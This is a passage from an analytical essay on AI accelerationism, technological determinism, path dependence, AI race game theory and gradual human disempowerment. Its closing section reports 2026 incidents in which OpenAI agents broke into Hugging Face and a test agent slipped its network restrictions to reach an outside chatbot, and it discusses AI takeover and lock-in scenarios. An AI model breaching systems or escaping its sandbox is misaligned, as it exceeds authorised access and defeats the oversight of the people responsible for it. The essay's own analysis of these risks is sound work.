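Verdon puts more weight on variety. He cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher: the more a population's members vary in fitness, the faster natural selection raises the average. Fitness here means success at leaving offspring, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone's life improves. Hsu suggested that worried people would accept plenty of variety as long as someone kept the risk of the worst outcomes low. Verdon said this trade is impossible, because great inventions come from the same extremes. Yet investors routinely make a similar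 trade. Limited liability lets them back hundreds of strange companies, because they can't lose more than they put into each one. Evolution can continue despite its failures for a similar reason, since one badly adapted animal doesn't wipe out its species, but an AI disaster that killed everyone would leave no population for selection to act on.

Critics often accuse e/acc of welcoming human extinction. In the forum discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a defender calls this a smear, because Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. In his notes, Verdon also predicts, without giving evidence, that intelligent machines without consciousness would lose out to conscious ones. But if consciousness is what makes a civilisation valuable, energy use is at best a rough guide to its value.

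### The debate over steering

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares much of Verdon's optimism but doesn't think acceleration will go in a good direction by itself. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that maximising profit won't automatically select them. His alternative, defensive acceleration (d/acc), favours technologies that protect people and spread power.

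Buterin and Verdon debated on 25 March 2026. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) describes the central question as whether people can steer acceleration at all. It summarizes e/acc as the view that "progress is the only path forward" and d/acc as the view that people should accelerate carefully "or risk losing control". According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a second-hand account, Buterin compared control of the best AI by a single company or state to a nuclear monopoly. Verdon answered that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than rules can concentrate it. The account objects that Buterin's cryptographic tools don't change the fact that only a few companies can make or afford the necessary chips. It also says Verdon has to explain why AI won't follow the same path as the internet, which spread information widely until a handful of platforms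 concentrated it again.

Neither summary records a formal concession by either man, but their positions overlap a good deal. Buterin wants technology to advance rather than keep the world as it is. Verdon accepts that AI power could become dangerously concentrated, and both see open-source software as part of the answer. The overlap is a bigger problem for Verdon, because if acceleration can end in a monopoly, speed alone isn't enough. On Manifold four months later, he called a large gap in AI power the greatest danger and gave advice on how to steer acceleration, urging listeners to contribute to open source and join alternative labs.

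They still disagree about whether anyone can slow AI down without creating a tyranny. In Hsu's version of the e/acc argument, a slowdown fails if even Singapore stays out, so it needs a world government, and whoever runs that government will rule everyone. The step from worldwide agreement to world government is weak. Nearly every country has phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer under a treaty, although cheats would gain much more from AI. Buterin has since moved further from Verdon. Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* that by November 2026 he was backing a slowdown in the race to build AI data centres. But he still doesn't support central control. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, his latest essay opposes a plan for one supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead.

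### Growth as a means

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October 2023, borrows Land's idea of a self-reinforcing machine and lists Beff Jezos among its "patron saints", but it bases its case for acceleration on economics rather than physics. Andreessen argues that technology lets people produce more with less, which lowers prices and raises wages, and that people's endless new wants create new work. He insists that the machine works for people, whereas Land calls humanity its temporary host.

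This gives acceleration a purpose outside itself and makes the argument easier to test. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, so nearly all the rest goes to everyone else. The estimate is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century. It can't show who will gain from AI, and it doesn't count harms such as pollution. If some kind of AI progress made most people poorer or less safe, Andreessen's own reasons would favour slowing it down. The manifesto barely allows for that possibility. It says any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, which it compares to murder.

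In a *Science* editorial, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, Okolo (2025) objects that accelerationists treat unrestricted progress as the solution to humanity's problems and stagnation as a greater danger than loss of control. She wants "public interest AI", which would serve public values as well as private interests and answer to democratic institutions. In her view, the purpose of AI has to come from the people who live with it. This avoids e/acc's leap from physics to ethics but raises the practical problem of how a divided public would agree on values in time to affect the technology.

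### Running to stand still

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa thinks acceleration itself makes this harder. In *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005, he separates three things that speed up in modern life: technology, social change, and the pace of life. Faster technology ought to give people more free time, but they often use the time they save to do more. Someone who can write an email in half the time a letter took, but writes four times as many, spends twice as long on correspondence.

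In his later work, Rosa argues that modern societies have to grow, speed up and innovate just to stay stable and keep what they have, which he calls dynamic stabilisation. If output per worker rises by 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years. If people still buy the same amount by then, the economy will need only half as many hours of work, and under present arrangements many people would lose their jobs and the state would lose their taxes. Growth that once promised a better life becomes a way to avoid falling behind. Rosa calls the result "frenetic standstill", in which everything keeps changing but people no longer feel they are going anywhere. Democracy suffers too, because citizens need time to argue and agree, and markets and technologies change faster than they can decide.

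Land and Rosa both see acceleration as a self-reinforcing process that has no goal and that politics can't keep up with. Land finds this exhilarating, or at least funny, while Rosa regards it as a loss. Rosa also thinks the pressure comes from institutions such as jobs, debts and pensions, which people made and could change. He may overstate how strongly those institutions force societies to keep growing. Japan's economy has grown by less than 1% a year on average since the early 1990s, and its courts, schools and elections have kept working. It has managed this partly by building up a public debt of more than twice its yearly output, so Japan may have found a way to live without much growth, or it may only have delayed the consequences.

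## Whether the order of inventions is fixed

Rosa thinks the pressure to accelerate comes from institutions that people made and could change. Technological determinists doubt that changing them would make much difference, because they think technologies arrive in a largely fixed order and form, whatever people choose.

### The determinist case for full automation

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, applied this view to AI in October 2025. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still ends up on the valley floor.

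Their argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. People often call the map of these dependencies the "tech tree", a term from strategy games. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes an attempt to draw a real one, with more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them.

Barnett and colleagues add that inventions tend to come soon after they become possible, often from several people at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available in about 2020, by the founders' estimate, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Societies without contact also develop similar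 technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been separated from Europe's for more than 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a professional army.

The last step in the founders' argument is that people can hold back a technology when something else does the job nearly as well, but not when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and failed within five years. They argue that AI could in principle do any task, so a country that refused it would fall far behind. In the essay, which ends with an invitation to apply for a job, the founders conclude that AI will replace human workers even if most people would prefer AI that assists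 them, and that the only real choice is whether to speed this up.

The point about dependence is hard to dispute, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than this one. If ten inventions require only electricity, electricity must come first, but the ten can follow in any of 3,628,800 orders, and some may never follow. The founders need the evidence on coincidence, convergence and bans to rule out most of those possibilities.

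### Heilbroner's more cautious version

The economist Robert Heilbroner made a similar argument almost sixty years earlier in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam mill a society with industrial capitalists, and asked why the steam mill came second. He thought technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", and offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often reach the same result at the same time. Technology makes no great leaps, so nobody in 1700 was trying to get power from the atom. Scientists can predict in broad terms what technology will be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

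He also explained what keeps the steps in order. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in ancient times, but a useful steam engine needs large, accurately made iron cylinders. In the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting a piston to a cylinder. An invention becomes possible only when there is the necessary knowledge, skilled industries that can make its parts, and enough capital to support those industries.

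Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies on whether the order of inventions is fixed, and he warned that people can easily see one machine follow another and conclude that it had to. He also thought society influences the direction of technology. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but there was little government interest or market demand in either country. They succeeded in America, which had high wages, no guild traditions and a government willing to pay.

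Heilbroner's most important qualification was that technology looks like an outside force mainly in one period of history, when markets drive it and the public still has only rudimentary means of controlling it. Barnett and colleagues also say that economic incentives fix technology's path, but they call those incentives unavoidable. If Heilbroner was right, changing the institutions behind the path could change the path.

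A technological trend may also be predictable because people work to meet the prediction. For decades, chip makers used Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to set their targets and coordinate their suppliers. The trend therefore partly reflects what they were aiming for, although *Progression of the Inevitable* cites it as one that nobody has managed to shift. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes two historians to point out that a belief that technology drives history can have real consequences even if it is false.

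### How often people make the same discovery

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries that several people had made independently. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed, since at least six men claimed to have invented it (quoted in Kelly 2010). By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 cases. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), a blog quoting the writer Brian Potter, Merton noticed that people had repeatedly discovered this pattern itself since the early nineteenth century. He thought multiple discovery was normal, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

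Lists like these can't show how common the pattern is, because they leave out everything that only one person discovered. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, brings together studies that tried to count all the work in some field:

| What researchers counted | Share with more than one independent discoverer |
|---|---|
| Research projects, from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | about 2.5% |
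| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | at most 5.6% |
| US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | about 0.02% |

The protein figure is the most reliable of these. Biologists usually submit a finished structure to a shared database before they publish it, so researchers can later see when two teams were unknowingly working on the same protein. The patent figure includes only overlaps that led to a formal decision.

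Suppose someone abandons an idea, and each year there is a 3% chance that someone else publishes it. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. At 10% a year, it is 12%. Clancy thinks the higher rate could be closer to the truth for ideas that look important in advance, because they attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. He concludes that the trunk of the tech tree is fairly secure, but its branches and twigs are not. Discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most fragile.

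The same counts can give a rough estimate of how many ideas nobody discovered. If λ is the average number of teams that reach an idea in some period, and they work independently, the chance that none of them reaches it is e^(−λ). If 3% of the discovered ideas have more than one discoverer, λ is about 0.06, and about 94% of the ideas within reach went undiscovered. If λ is 3, only 5% go undiscovered, and 84% of those discovered have more than one discoverer. So Merton could be right about famous discoveries even if most ordinary ones happen only once. The calculation treats every idea in a group as equally easy to find, and it leaves out ideas that nobody was in a position to have.

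Researchers also use citation records to look for multiple discoveries. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, group papers together when later researchers cite them in place of the same older work. They find that breakthroughs come in groups and take this as support for Merton. But two papers can replace the same predecessor with different ideas, and Li and colleagues report that the discoveries in a group are not independent. The usual citation measure is also unreliable. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that one missing citation can move a paper from one end of the scale to the other. The measure can also miss a simultaneous breakthrough if one of the papers cites the other.

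Wars have come closer to an experiment because they limited contact between scientists. After 1914, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics moved further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years asking colleagues about a problem that had stumped him. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier, he learned that they had done a lot of work on such problems. But Clancy says it is far from clear that Soviet results greatly improved American mathematics as a whole, perhaps because Americans already had the most important ones.

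Inventions also don't always appear soon after they become possible. Potter, again quoted in (Roughly) Daily, gives the example of the maser, the forerunner of the laser. The science and technology behind it had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

### Societies that took other paths

Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI to represent individual users, answered Mechanize's essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He named Mechanize's position after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He thinks believing technology is predestined lets people who speed it up avoid blame for the results.

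Drago's best example is the wheel. Barnett and colleagues include it among the inventions that separate civilisations arrived at, but the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys and never on carts. A common explanation, which Macmillan's *Trade and Technology* also gives, is that Mesoamerica had no horses or oxen to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. The Incas also needed records to govern their empire, as the Spanish did, but they had no writing as Europeans knew it. Macmillan describes how their officials instead kept population and economic records on khipus, which are sets of coloured and knotted strings.

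The comparison with the Aztecs also shows how much timing can vary. People in the Near East were smelting iron more than 2,500 years before Cortés landed, but the Aztecs still weren't when he arrived. Even if Spain and the Aztecs were on the same technological path, Spain's lead helped it conquer them.

Mexicans adopted the cart from the Spanish. A determinist could point to the wheeled vehicles in Mexico City today, but they show that useful technologies spread, not that every society would have invented them. Once two societies meet, nobody can find out what each would have done alone.

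Some determinists doubt that ancient societies are relevant. In *No True Scotland*, part of a 2026 series on how differently technology could have developed, Maas argues that there is no fair way to exclude them. If a civilisation is defined as a society with monuments, roads and a standing army, then all civilisations have them by definition. Counting only societies that prepared the way for the Industrial Revolution doesn't help much either, because historians disagree about whether the revolution depended most on coal, printing, metalworking or a culture of improvement.

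Maas also warns that the surviving evidence favours societies that built in stone. In the second century, the Kushan Empire built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that may have been 400 to 700 feet tall. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire, and eventually nothing remained.

Maas makes a good case for including such societies, but he doesn't settle how much weight they should get. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that the kind of competition AI companies face narrows the choice of technologies. A llama driver in the Andes had no rival company trying to undercut him with a cart. The ancient cases show that more than one path can work, but they are weak evidence that companies under competitive pressure could choose a different one.

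### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues themselves raise two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They explain the decline of nuclear power in the United States by the availability of coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity. This seems right but incomplete, and it leaves a lot of room for choice. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors and the United States less than a fifth, although both countries have had the technology since the 1950s.

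Drago adds that people can create substitutes. Solar and wind power couldn't compete with fossil fuels for a long time, but governments and investors supported them until they could. So even if people can give up a technology only when they have an alternative, they can sometimes work on the alternative first.

Human cloning is harder for the determinists to explain. Scientists in China announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by the method that produced Dolly the sheep, but nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Barnett and colleagues say this looks at first like a genuine counterexample. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been possible for only about one generation. This is plausible, because a ban is easier to keep when nobody gains much by breaking it.

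However, the founders have now excluded nuclear power because it has substitutes, and cloning because its benefits come slowly. Drago complains that this makes their theory impossible to refute, since they can always say that a technology people gave up wasn't decisive enough. They could answer this by naming the decisive technologies in advance. They do this for full automation but set no deadline, so no amount of delay would prove them wrong.

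Some consider nuclear weapons the real test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful. Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that countries abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Some of those countries relied on an ally's weapons instead, and nine states have their own today. Individual states can evidently do without a powerful technology even while others keep it.

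Maas also describes technologies that never got far enough to be famous. English inventors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Such cases are easy to overlook, and people who notice them tend to assume the technology wouldn't have worked.

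Sometimes they are right to assume so. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to the idea that petrol engines were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and had a short range. He doesn't expect restraint to be easy for AI. Restraint was easier when a single institution controlled a technology, or when a project needed many years of work before it could make money, and neither is true of AI.

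### How early luck can last

Path dependence is a middle case between a fixed order and pure chance, in which early and partly accidental choices make some later outcomes much more likely than others. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, remarked that parts of the idea were still unclear a decade after "history matters" became fashionable among economists. A simple model makes the idea more precise.

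An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first, rises to 2/3 after one red, and to 3/4 after two. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

and the urn then has four red balls and one blue, so red has 4/5 of the urn. Red was no better than blue, but from this position it has about a 94% chance of keeping a majority in the long run. Later draws make much less difference. The first one moves red's share by 17 percentage points, and the hundredth moves it by less than one.

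If each draw instead adds a ball of the opposite colour, the early draws stop mattering, and the shares of red and blue approach one half however the urn begins. Adding the same colour suits technologies that attract more users, money and skilled workers as they become popular, while adding the opposite colour suits cases where a crowded field makes the alternatives more attractive. Neither rule allows for one colour being better than the other, which determinists think usually decides the outcome.

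Paul David's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that manufacturers sold, which gave manufacturers a reason to keep selling it. Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, argued in 1990 that there was little good evidence that any other layout was faster. If they are right, QWERTY may have become standard by luck without slowing typists down.

Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, thinks path dependence in technology is strong but limited. Inventors can combine existing technologies in so many ways that they have tried only a small fraction of them, and technologies that get an early lead tend to keep it. But nature has a limited number of regularities to exploit, and people can discover them in many ways. He expects policy to have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but he expects the major kinds of technology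 to appear sooner or later anyway.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described path dependence within AI in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery". An idea wins this lottery when it suits the chips and software researchers already have, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

For decades, other approaches outperformed neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading AI models. Researchers had most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but training a large network takes an enormous number of multiplications, and ordinary processors could do only a few at a time. Graphics chips can do thousands at once, a capability manufacturers had developed mainly for video games. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, a group at Stanford trained one of similar size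 on three machines with graphics chips.

*Paths Untaken* suggests that neural networks may have arrived decades late because attention and funding had gone to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. But Maas, who wrote the paper, has commented that this wasn't really a permanent lock-in. Neural networks succeeded once the hardware suited them, as a determinist would expect of a better technology. The delay gives some support to Grace's view that early AI designs shape later ones, but it suggests that the influence lasts decades rather than forever.

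Hardware has continued to influence the choice of designs. In 2017 another Google team introduced the transformer, now the basis of most leading language models. One advantage was that it made fuller use of graphics chips than older designs, which read a text one step at a time. In 2022 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a chip with special features for transformers. When Albert Gu and Tri Dao proposed a rival design called Mamba in 2023, they also had to devise an algorithm to make it run fast on existing chips. As in the first urn, each success improves the transformer's chances of another. Researchers don't know whether a better design has lost out as a result, because nobody has spent comparable sums on the alternatives.

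### Whether, when, in what form and for whom

Barnett and colleagues claim that people will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever they choose. This claim combines separate questions about whether anyone will invent something, when, in what form, and who will use it for what.

The determinists have the best case on whether AI that can do most human work will be built. Many well-funded companies are trying to build it. If it can be built, one company stopping probably won't prevent it, though an agreement that stopped all of them might.

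When it will arrive is much less certain, and Mechanize advises hastening it, which makes sense only if people can change the date. Drago lists decisions that brought today's AI forward, including Google's publication of the transformer and the donations that funded OpenAI's early work as a nonprofit. Mechanize's founders concede that restrictions can cause delay but treat this as unimportant. Yet in Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, a delay of a few years can prevent a catastrophe if safety research moves fast enough.

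A technology's form can vary even when its function doesn't. The Inca, for example, kept records on knotted cords called khipus. For AI, form includes the model's design and whether companies build it to assist workers or replace them, a choice that depends largely on which is more profitable.

Who uses a technology, and for what, can remain open long after its invention. Barnett and colleagues mention that Catholic monarchs tried to control the printing press through licences and censorship but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. That was true of Europe as a whole, but Protestantism hardly spread in Spain, which had the same presses and a more effective Inquisition.

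## How competition sets a course nobody chose

People can usually refuse a technology, and some do, so determinists have to explain why refusals so rarely last. Allan Dafoe attributes this to competition, in a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism. A country or company may turn down a technology that makes its rivals richer or stronger, but it then falls behind them until it adopts the technology or loses its influence. On this view, the pressure comes from rivalry between people, so it could weaken if the rivalry did.

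### Free choices, predictable results

In the 1630s Japan's rulers cut off most foreign trade, and for about two hundred years they could largely ignore European advances in ships and guns. In 1853 American steam warships sailed into Edo Bay, and their commander demanded that Japan open its ports. By 1905 Japan had its own modern steam-powered fleet, which destroyed most of a Russian fleet.

Dafoe thinks that whether societies choose their technology can depend on the scale being studied. Within one country and a few decades, laws, tastes and accidents can settle what people build, so a historian of eighteenth-century Japan might well conclude that societies do choose. Over centuries and across many rivals, societies whose choices left them weak in war or trade lost territory or copied the winners, so the survivors look alike. The great powers of 1900, for example, all had the same kinds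 of weapons and factories.

The theory should work best when a technology's advantage is large and comes soon, and when rivals can reach each other. It explains little about features that don't affect wealth or power. Competition can explain why nearly every industrial country built railways, but not why most trains keep left in France and right in Germany. Like the Mechanize founders' determinism, the theory is hard to refute unless someone names the decisive technologies in advance.

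### Two kinds of race

Suppose two AI developers can each either race or be careful, which means testing thoroughly and waiting when something looks wrong. The table gives one developer's payoffs in two different games, on an arbitrary scale. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

| The company's choice | Game 1, rival careful | Game 1, rival races | Game 2, rival careful | Game 2, rival races |
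|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the first game, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had raced.

The second game is a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Here the best reply to a careful rival is care, and the best reply to a racing rival is to race. Let q be the chance that the rival is careful. The expected payoffs are

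care: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

racing: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

so care is better when q is above 50%. Two companies that would both prefer to be careful can still end up racing because neither trusts the other.

The two games need different remedies. In the second, good evidence that the rival is being careful, such as outside inspections or published test results, is enough. In the first, a company with that evidence still gains more by racing than by being careful too, so someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make care the better choice whatever the rival does.

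The games differ in what a lone racer can expect. A company that thinks the winner will dominate the industry for decades is probably in the first game. One that fears losing control of its own system, even if it wins, may be in the second, so convincing evidence of danger could move companies from the first game to the second. But every company has to be convinced, because one that still thinks it is in the first game will race, and a rival that knows this will race too. Trust is also harder when there are more companies. If being careful is worthwhile only when five rivals are all careful, and they decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to be careful for there to be a 50% chance that all five are.

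Companies compete again with each new model, which can give them a reason to be careful. In the first game, a company that races against a careful rival immediately gains 1. If the rival then races in every later round, the company loses 1 each time. Being careful is therefore worthwhile if each round has at least a 50% chance of leading to another. A company that expects the next model to settle the race for good doesn't have this reason to be careful, because it expects no later rounds.

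In both games, a company does better when its rival is careful, whatever it plans to do itself. Even a company determined to race therefore has reason to call for everyone to slow down, so we can't tell from its public statements which game it thinks it is in.

### Futures almost nobody would choose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers where such pressures could lead if they continued for a very long time. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still be good, but it would differ greatly and persistently from what the most powerful groups would have picked if they had been able to.

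His main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, so most people would probably have rejected the change, but they had no way to decide collectively.

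Competition can also change what the competitors want. Assadi imagines digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. The ones that work hardest would get the most work and make the most copies, and after many generations the minds might care about little besides work. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, they would no longer be conscious, because consciousness didn't help them compete.

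Assadi grants that countries now survive many choices that put them at a disadvantage. For instance, he thinks they restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But he gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, if resources are limited, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could push it back down to subsistence. Second, technology now changes too quickly for selection to weed out institutions that suit one stage of it badly. If progress slowed or stopped, selection could catch up, so a slower world might not be easier to steer.

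He describes three conditions, any one of which could prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but do harm in the long run. States might create one voluntarily, or a single country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, by Assadi's figures, and a similar acceleration could take a country that starts at 15% much further. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small fraction of the time that the Earth can support life.

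Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They watched each other, so they needed no outside enforcement. States find this harder because they hide their strength and can't bind themselves to keep promises. Technology might help with both problems, but a state could rig the shared technology. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that seemed to work properly but secretly gave false results. The winning program could identify an object with a tiny amount of nuclear material as a weapon, so a country would get credit for dismantling it.

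Groups with a strong defensive advantage could ignore their competitors and live as they liked. For example, the sea protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean from farmers until ships could reach the islands.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom reached the stricter conclusion that if evolution leads somewhere bad by default, people can escape only through a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top. The economist Robin Hanson is less worried about the need for a world government. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* he points out that policies already converge across the world because the elites who set them share a culture. That makes coordination look easier than Bostrom feared, but elites who think alike can also make the same mistake everywhere at once.

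Assadi turns his three conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts these at 80%, 70% and 60% should give an evolutionary future at least a 34% chance, before allowing for extinction or an AI takeover. Three equal probabilities would each have to be about 21% to bring that chance below 1%. That requires being nearly 80% sure that the third escape route would work even after the first two had failed.

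However, the formula wrongly assumes that competition always leads somewhere unwanted when all three conditions are missing. States spread mass schooling partly because they wanted capable soldiers and workers, for example, but most parents would have chosen schools anyway. To give a true minimum, the formula would need a fourth probability, that competition favors something other than what people want, which Assadi doesn't estimate.

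### When people could start to steer

The essay *The Choice Transition* considers how choice could replace competition as the main influence on history. Physics gave rise to biological evolution, and evolution to culture, without any foresight. People can plan ahead, but they do it well mainly on small and medium scales, as with a building or a vaccination campaign. The modern world, with its nuclear weapons and social media, is not what people in the 1870s hoped to leave to their great-great-grandchildren.

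According to the essay, deliberate steering will very likely become the dominant force at some point. This could happen once a sufficiently powerful person, group or AI system understands what new forces are emerging, cares about the long term, and can coordinate well enough to act. The change would probably be permanent, because whoever was steering could stop rival forces from growing.

AI could make competition easier to steer by improving forecasts and letting assistants negotiate thousands of agreements that people have no time for. Two governments could also give their secrets to AI negotiators and delete them after reaching a deal, which would help when each side hides its strength. But AI could also make steering harder. Companies today can act on some scruples because their competitors are also run by people with consciences and can't expand without limit. AI-run companies might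 have neither restriction, which would leave even well-meaning owners less room to act well.

The transition could go badly because steering can serve almost any values. An immortal dictator would fit the definition of steering, just as a well-informed democracy would. A dictator may even find it easier, since one ruler doesn't have to reconcile billions of people's wishes. If AI also speeds up research, one group could take control while most people were still trying to understand what had changed, and the result would be lock-in. The essay quotes C. S. Lewis, who worried that a generation with complete power over its descendants would leave them weaker than itself, however many machines it gave them.

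One reader of the essay doubted that steering could be secure, because it would have to control every kind of competition forever. That includes competition between ideas inside the steering group, since people learn by trying different things and keeping what works. If this is right, the choice between steering and evolution is less final than the essay suggests, and a society might have to keep reclaiming control.

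### Losing influence without a takeover

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how competition could take control away from people even if every AI system followed its instructions. Governments, companies and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each company has a good reason to use it, and those that refuse will fall behind. As AI replaces more workers, people lose the power to withhold their labour or taxes, which is part of why institutions responded to them.

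Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens. The paper also predicts that losses in one area will cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on influencing laws, and the new laws can make it easier to replace people elsewhere.

Mechanize's founders argued that full automation was inevitable. Kulveit replied that they had assumed humanity would always coordinate poorly. He thinks large-scale deliberate action is becoming more common, and that a civilisation capable of it could choose which technologies to develop. In practice, he expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. He also reminded Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, that in 2023 Barnett had described AI systems slowly taking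 over jobs and then power, and had called the result very bad. Barnett had suggested that people could avoid this by using AI to see the danger coming and asking it what to do.

Barnett answered that he objects to AI systems seizing power by force, but objects far less to their gaining it through legal rights and trade. He expects automation to create so much wealth that investments, welfare and charity could easily support everyone.

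He may be right that it would be cheap. The disagreement is over why anyone would keep paying once people had nothing to bargain with. Societies already support millions of retired people, but retired people vote, and their children work and pay taxes. Another participant in the discussion thought soldiers mattered more than workers. In his view, rulers began treating ordinary people well when firearms made mass armies useful, and they will stop when AI weapons make those armies useless. Kulveit doubted that force is a special case, because one kind of power can be used to gain another, as when a state hires mercenaries with oil money.

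### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI held back alone several times in 2026, which should be very hard for a leading AI company if competition is as strong as these arguments assume.

The first occasion followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, and promised to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned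 training run was still on hold. The company described "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

Even so, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the model used so much computing power that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with too few chips for its customers may lose less by pausing training, although there is no evidence that this was OpenAI's motive.

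On 20 September an agent in a closed test environment found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It abandoned the training run involved. Ordinary users kept access to ChatGPT throughout, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报.

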